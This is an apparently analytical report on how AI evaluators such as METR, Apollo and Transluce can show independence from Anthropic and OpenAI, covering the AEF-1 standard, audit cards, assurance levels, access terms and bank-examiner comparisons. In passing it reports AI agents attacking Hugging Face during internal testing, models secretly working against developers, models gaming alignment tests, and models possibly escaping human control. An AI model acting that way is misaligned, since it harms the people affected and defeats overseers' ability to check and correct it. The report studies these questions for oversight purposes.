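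Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, examined whether people's reaction to an admission of doubt depends on what they already believe. They expected it to reduce trust more among people who already agreed with the finding, and according to the paper's title, prior beliefs do matter. If the expected pattern holds for AI, a hedged warning could lose more trust among readers who already fear the technology than among sceptics.

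The clearest benefit of communicating uncertainty comes if the finding later turns out to be wrong. Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, had 800 people read a fictional health authority's announcement that a new vaccine was not linked to heart inflammation. New evidence then overturned the announcement. The authority lost less trust if it had communicated uncertainty from the start. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar experiment about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. Trust in a government representative generally fell when the vaccines proved less effective than announced, but it fell less among people who had first received a cautious message.

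Experts who did not hedge have a harder time after their findings prove wrong. In a dissertation on public trust in psychology, Wingen found that people trusted the field less after learning that many of its findings had failed when other researchers repeated the studies, and that the lost trust was hard to restore. Correcting mistakes is still right, because otherwise false findings stay in use. But a correction is unlikely to restore an auditor's reputation quickly, so auditors have good reason to state their doubts in the first report.

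### Applying the results to AI evaluators

Americans in 2009 had heard about global warming for years from many sources, so the climate emails were only a small part of what they knew. METR is probably as unfamiliar to most people as Dr. Martinez, so Barnes and colleagues' experiment resembles METR's situation more closely than the climate surveys do. But if only a third of Americans remembered the emails after months of news coverage, hardly any will notice a dispute about an AI evaluator's funding.

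Even results about scientists may not carry over from one field to another. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* (2026) notes that people consistently trust climate scientists less than scientists in general, and that existing studies are hard to compare because their samples and measures differ. AI evaluators differ even more from the scientists in these studies, because many are not academics and they work with permission from the companies they assess.

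Prebunking would be especially awkward for AI evaluators. Carey and colleagues assumed that nearly all their American participants had already heard claims of election fraud, so their prebunking articles were unlikely to introduce anyone to the accusation. But a public campaign answering the charges against METR would introduce those charges to most of its audience. It would make more sense to explain METR's methods and funding to the legislators, officials and journalists who are likely to hear the charges anyway.

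Election officials could also answer false claims with facts that were simply reassuring. METR cannot do this for every charge, because some of its staff have friends at AI companies and some of its donors own shares in them. The studies of disclosure are a better guide to answering these charges than the election trials. A short factual answer should help against a false charge, such as that Anthropic pays METR, and would probably help more if it came from someone listeners would expect to side with the critics, like the Republican judges.

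These experiments mainly used students and members of paid online panels, and did not include the readers who matter most to an evaluator. Technical readers may be harder to distract. Barnes and colleagues mention an earlier study in which scientists rated the quality of a researcher's methods as much more important than the source of funding. But those scientists were describing what they considered important, and people who sincerely believe that funding doesn't influence them can still react to it.

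The climate megastudy's design could test this. Its researchers planned to compare 20 messages in one large American sample, including an explanation of peer review, a correction of mistaken beliefs about research funding and an account of the oil industry's campaign against climate science. About a week later, they would resurvey the people who had seen the five most effective messages. A smaller trial could give legislative staff a real evaluation report, followed by an accusation about the evaluator's donors. For half of the staff, the report would already have disclosed those donors, so researchers could measure whether disclosing a tie first makes it less damaging when a critic brings it up.

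## Rules meant to make AI evaluators independent and checkable

AI evaluators that want to disclose their ties before a critic does now have a written standard for deciding which ties count. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced terms on which outsiders could examine their work. Other researchers have proposed going further, with graded audits and a body to supervise the auditors.

### The AEF-1 standard

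The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of many of these groups, has produced a letter on embedded evaluation and a standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). An evaluator that follows AEF-1 confirms that the developer had no organisational or financial control over it, discloses potential conflicts of interest, and completes a checklist. Transluce plans to use the standard to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. These rules address the most direct accusation against evaluators, that the company they evaluate secretly controls them.

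After Joe Bak-Coleman criticised the forum's members in November for their ties to the AI industry, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) compares the standard to Swiss cheese and quotes the clauses he finds too weak.

Bak-Coleman's clearest example is a checklist question about whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". A team can truthfully answer no even if one member left the company last month and another has a job offer from it. METR answered no in its November assessment of Anthropic, although one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosure section as evidence, so METR apparently told readers about the talks, but anyone who read only the checklist would have missed them.

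A general clause in AEF-1 also requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A job offer is plainly a potential conflict, so an evaluator who hid one would break the standard. The table compares the wording Bak-Coleman quotes or describes with his five main objections.

| Objection | Specific rule in AEF-1 | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
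| Recent jobs, past consulting and job offers | A question about current employment | All three, unless the evaluator reports them under the general clause |
| Control by a competitor | Disclosure of a competitor's equity stake | It does not forbid the control |
| Family ties | A rule on shares that a spouse, partner or dependant owns directly | Shares that belong to a sister, for example |
| Donors' stakes in AI companies | None, according to Bak-Coleman | Donors who profit if the company does well |
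| The wish to be invited back | None, according to Bak-Coleman | Pressure on every evaluator that needs the company's consent |

The general clause leaves evaluators to judge their own ties, which people do poorly. Much of the first gap would close if evaluators also had to disclose whether anyone on the team had worked for, advised or discussed a job with the company in the past four years. The scientific journal PNAS already treats ties from the 48 months before submission as relevant. Bak-Coleman names two people whose ties would have had to be disclosed. One had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated an OpenAI model. The other went from OpenAI to METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI.

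Goodfire, one of the four groups assessing OpenAI, illustrates the objection about competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, it could gain from a report that embarrasses OpenAI, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire only to disclose this. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

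Under a rule used by American heart specialists, an expert with a tie to a relevant company, including a competitor, may join the discussion of a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations affected. The cancer agency IARC treated Christopher Portier similarly. An evaluation team could let a former OpenAI employee explain how the company's systems work but leave the conclusions to others.

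More disclosure would answer most of these objections, but not the last, because it is already well known that METR would like Anthropic to invite it back. METR's investigators admitted that a similar concern influenced their Hugging Face report. The admission helped readers, but only a right of access that the company cannot withdraw would remove the pressure.

### Audit cards and assurance levels

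Leon Staufer, Stephen Casper and two co-authors proposed a broader kind of disclosure in *Audit Cards* (2025). An audit card is a structured summary that accompanies an evaluation and covers who the auditors were, what they examined, which methods they used, what access they had, how they protected the process from interference and who reviewed the work. Most of the existing reports the researchers checked left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest or access to the model.

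A card would help most with accusations that rest on missing information. For the METR investigator whose spouse joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, a card could have stated when the talks began and whether anyone had reviewed the conflict. It would not help against a critic who considers the marriage disqualifying regardless of when the talks began.

Readers also need to know how much an audit could have found. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues considered the best practice of early 2026, auditors depend heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out any important deception by the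 company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

The levels would make it harder for a company to oversell an audit, as Gyges accused Amodei of doing. A published level would have settled what METR could and could not establish. Its November assessment seems to fall between the two lower levels. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and spoke to researchers. But it relied on these records and interviews and did not ask to try the models itself, so a false record might have misled it.

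Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions on which their conclusions depend, and want an audit to lapse when those conditions change. This would protect auditors as well as the public. If a company retrains a model in June and the model misbehaves in July, a critic could not fairly blame the auditor who passed the old version in May.

### Who should write the rules

AEF-1 comes from an association of evaluators, so critics can object that evaluators are writing the rules for their own work. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues argued that producing more standards could do harm, because they would conflict and companies would ignore them. They proposed a permanent board to develop auditing methods and keep them current, as other industries have done. Companies could then no longer pick whichever standard was easiest to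 meet.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with more power. It would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to supervise the firms that audit listed companies.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, thinks the science is not yet developed enough to support the current talk of auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control (Cotra, 2026). Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. Companies also rarely make precise safety claims that an auditor could prove false.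 She would rather they published more of the evidence, so that standards can develop from open argument.

This objection is strong against a board that certifies models as safe. If the board approved a method too early, companies could follow it to the letter and stop looking for better ones. The objection is much weaker against rules about the auditors' own conduct. A board could start with those rules, since forbidding a reviewer from negotiating for a job with the company under review doesn't require a theory of machine deception.

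### Anthropic's terms with METR

Two METR reviews of the same Anthropic risk report show how much the terms of review changed in a few weeks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old terms, which let Anthropic veto publication and redact anything it liked. Their only source was the company's internal report. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made small changes after hearing its comments but did not alter any conclusions. But reviewers who know a company can suppress their work may write more cautiously from the first draft, and outsiders cannot measure this effect.

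Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports under the arrangement announced in October. Anthropic can still require some redactions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's expectations for evaluators, set out in its announcement, include financial and operational independence from the company. Borrowed laptops and desks are a mild form of operational dependence, though a secure office may be the only practical place to do the work.

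METR alone chose the methods and conclusions of its November assessment, and Brinsa reports that it got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR published an adverse finding that Anthropic could have vetoed under the old terms. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less certain and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

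Control over redaction still mattered a great deal. In METR's main analysis, one benchmark score had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR relied partly on evidence that Anthropic later removed to choose within that range. It conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

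METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, adding that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Given the table, critics can't fairly say that METR hid how much was missing, but they could still suspect that Anthropic removed whatever looked worst. An independent referee with access to the full text could check this and publish only whether each redaction protected a real secret.

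### OpenAI's terms with four assessors

OpenAI gave each of its assessors a different job. The table draws on Transluce's announcement and on statements by OpenAI and Apollo Research quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
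| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and will publish some of what it learns |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |

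Transluce has published the fullest account of its terms. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the six weeks and will report which requests OpenAI refused. If they disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the complete, unredacted findings.

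These terms answer the charge that OpenAI pays for a good result, and they let readers see where OpenAI said no. Critics could still claim that OpenAI chose friendly examiners, and Transluce could respond by reporting how many people OpenAI rejected and why. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a more serious problem, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during internal testing. If Transluce found something similar in an unreleased model, the committee would learn of it but the public would not.

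Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule about publishing what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, such as from a log. The rule protects OpenAI against careless or mistaken employees, but it also gives the company some control over which damaging statements by employees Apollo can publish. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse.

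OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is one of the seven principles the company released in September. Security researchers often give a company time to repair a flaw that attackers could use, and the same delay makes sense for a weakness in a safeguard. It makes less sense for a finding that the company's tests are poor, because attackers can't use that finding. A short maximum delay, announced in advance, would address the suspicion that OpenAI might hold back an awkward report until after a product launch.

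Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors, but argued that it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. Goodfire's findings may make OpenAI's models safer, but hiring a specialist to help debug training is not an audit, and OpenAI would do better not to count it as one.

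Oversight that relies on free work by non-profits is also fragile. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that donations are too unpredictable and suggests that the leading developers pay into a common fund. An assessor would then not lose its income by displeasing one company. But the plan would start the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an association the developers set up. Unless someone other than the developers decided who received the money, an assessor would have a reason to avoid displeasing any of them.

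### Who can end the arrangements

Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks and Apollo's lasts four months, so OpenAI can end either relationship by declining to renew it, without having to expel the evaluator. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller follow-up assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce's published terms allow appeals about access and redactions but do not cover ending the pilot early.

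The October terms did not resolve Gyges's objection that METR has access to Anthropic only with the company's consent. METR can also resign publicly, which would embarrass Anthropic, but it could carry out that threat only once and would lose access to the models it most wants to study.

In the United States, a listed company that dismisses its financial auditor must announce this within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements between them. The auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. AI companies could promise now to do the same with their evaluators. They could still drop an evaluator after a critical report, but they would have to announce it and disclose such disagreements.

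### How resident bank examiners compare

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, so American bank examination is the fairest regime to compare with METR's. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the US Treasury, keeps teams of examiners inside the largest national banks.

| | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The government office, from fees that every national bank must pay | METR's donors, while Anthropic supplies equipment and a workspace |
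| Who appoints | The government office | METR, with Anthropic's agreement |
| Moving to the company | Senior examiners must generally wait a year | No legal waiting period |
| Access | A legal power to examine the bank's affairs | Anthropic can refuse a request |
| Power over the company | Binding orders and fines | Publication |
| What the public sees | Very little, since examination reports are confidential | Conclusions and any evidence that Anthropic does not redact |

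The last two rows show why a bank examiner can work without public trust. If an examiner finds that a bank has too little capital, the office can order the bank to raise more, even if the public distrusts the examiner. METR can only publish its findings and hope that someone acts. It therefore needs to be more open than a bank examiner, although the company it examines controls much of what it may reveal.

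Regulators do not always use their legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve, which had supervised it, concluded that its own staff had failed to appreciate some of the bank's weaknesses and had not made it fix others quickly enough. This happened without anyone having to bribe the staff or threaten to shut them out. A government evaluator inside Anthropic could become just as slow to object after a few years of working beside people it liked and respected.

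The one-year wait is also a modest safeguard, because it applies only to senior examiners who have worked closely with a particular bank, and they can join another bank in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods in both directions, so that someone who leaves a company also waits before auditing it. OpenAI has included cooling-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessors, which goes further than AEF-1's question about current employment.

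### One critical report under two regimes

METR's review of Anthropic's July models can serve as a test. METR wrote it under the terms described above and judged the models low-risk, but possibly past the company's early-warning threshold.

Suppose a law had required the review, and METR had published the same conclusion in the same words. Under this law, a public board chooses METR, appoints it for five years and pays it from a levy on all large developers. METR's reviewers may not own shares in AI companies or discuss jobs with Anthropic, and they must wait two years before joining the company. An official at the board decides what Anthropic may redact, and a second team reads the full text.

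| Charge of bias | Under the terms of late 2026 | Under the stricter regime |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic removed the most damaging evidence | Possible | Unlikely, because an official decides and a second team checks |
| METR softened its wording to keep its access | Possible | Unlikely, though METR may want the board to reappoint it |
| A reviewer hoped for a job at Anthropic | Possible, since one evaluator was in talks | Weaker, because any job is two years away |
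| METR's donors profit if Anthropic does well | Possible, since some have invested in it | Weaker, because the levy pays for the review |
| Reviewers have friends at Anthropic | Possible | Possible |
| Reviewers expect a catastrophe and see one coming | Possible | Possible |
| The government wanted this result | Unlikely | Possible |

The first five charges all say, in effect, that METR is captured by AI companies, which casts doubt on its reassurances but not on its warnings. The stricter rules would therefore help most when an evaluator reports reassuring results, which is also when a company most wants to quote them.

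Independence rules don't address the suspicion that METR's staff are alarmists. The staff could sell all their shares and move to another city and still believe that AI might kill everyone. Putting a sceptic on the second team would help reduce that suspicion.

The charge of political influence is new under the stricter regime. As at the American testing centre, it could weaken warnings and reassurances alike.

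### What stricter rules would cost

Strict independence rules would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. In a hypothetical example, 200 people could lead an evaluation of an advanced model, 120 of them have worked for a leading developer in the past four years, and 30 of the other 80 have a spouse or close relative who works for one. A rule that excluded both groups would leave 50 people to examine every company. Those 50 might be the least biased, but few of them would have seen firsthand how a large model is trained.

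Requiring all 200 to disclose their ties would have almost no downside, and most of what Bak-Coleman asks for is of this kind. The heart specialists' rule falls in between. It would let the other 150 advise and run tests, but only the 50 could draw conclusions. Waiting periods have a bigger downside because they discourage recruits. A young researcher who joined METR would be unable to take some of the best-paid jobs in the field for a time, and METR would probably have to pay more to attract the same people.

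A legal right of access could also make companies less forthcoming. Anthropic gave METR more than METR expected when it was free to give nothing. A company under a legal duty may have its lawyers read every request and hand over only what the law requires. Evaluators would gain a guaranteed minimum of access but might lose some of the informal help they use to work out what to ask for.

Government appointment has its own dangers, as the pause on the American testing centre's reports has shown. The same problem has affected the accounting board that Brundage and colleagues take as a model. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which appoints the board's members, removed the chairman in June 2021, less than five months after a change of president. The board kept inspecting audit firms under new leadership. A similar body for AI would supervise companies that presidents publicly court and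 quarrel with, so each new administration would have a stronger motive to choose its own people.
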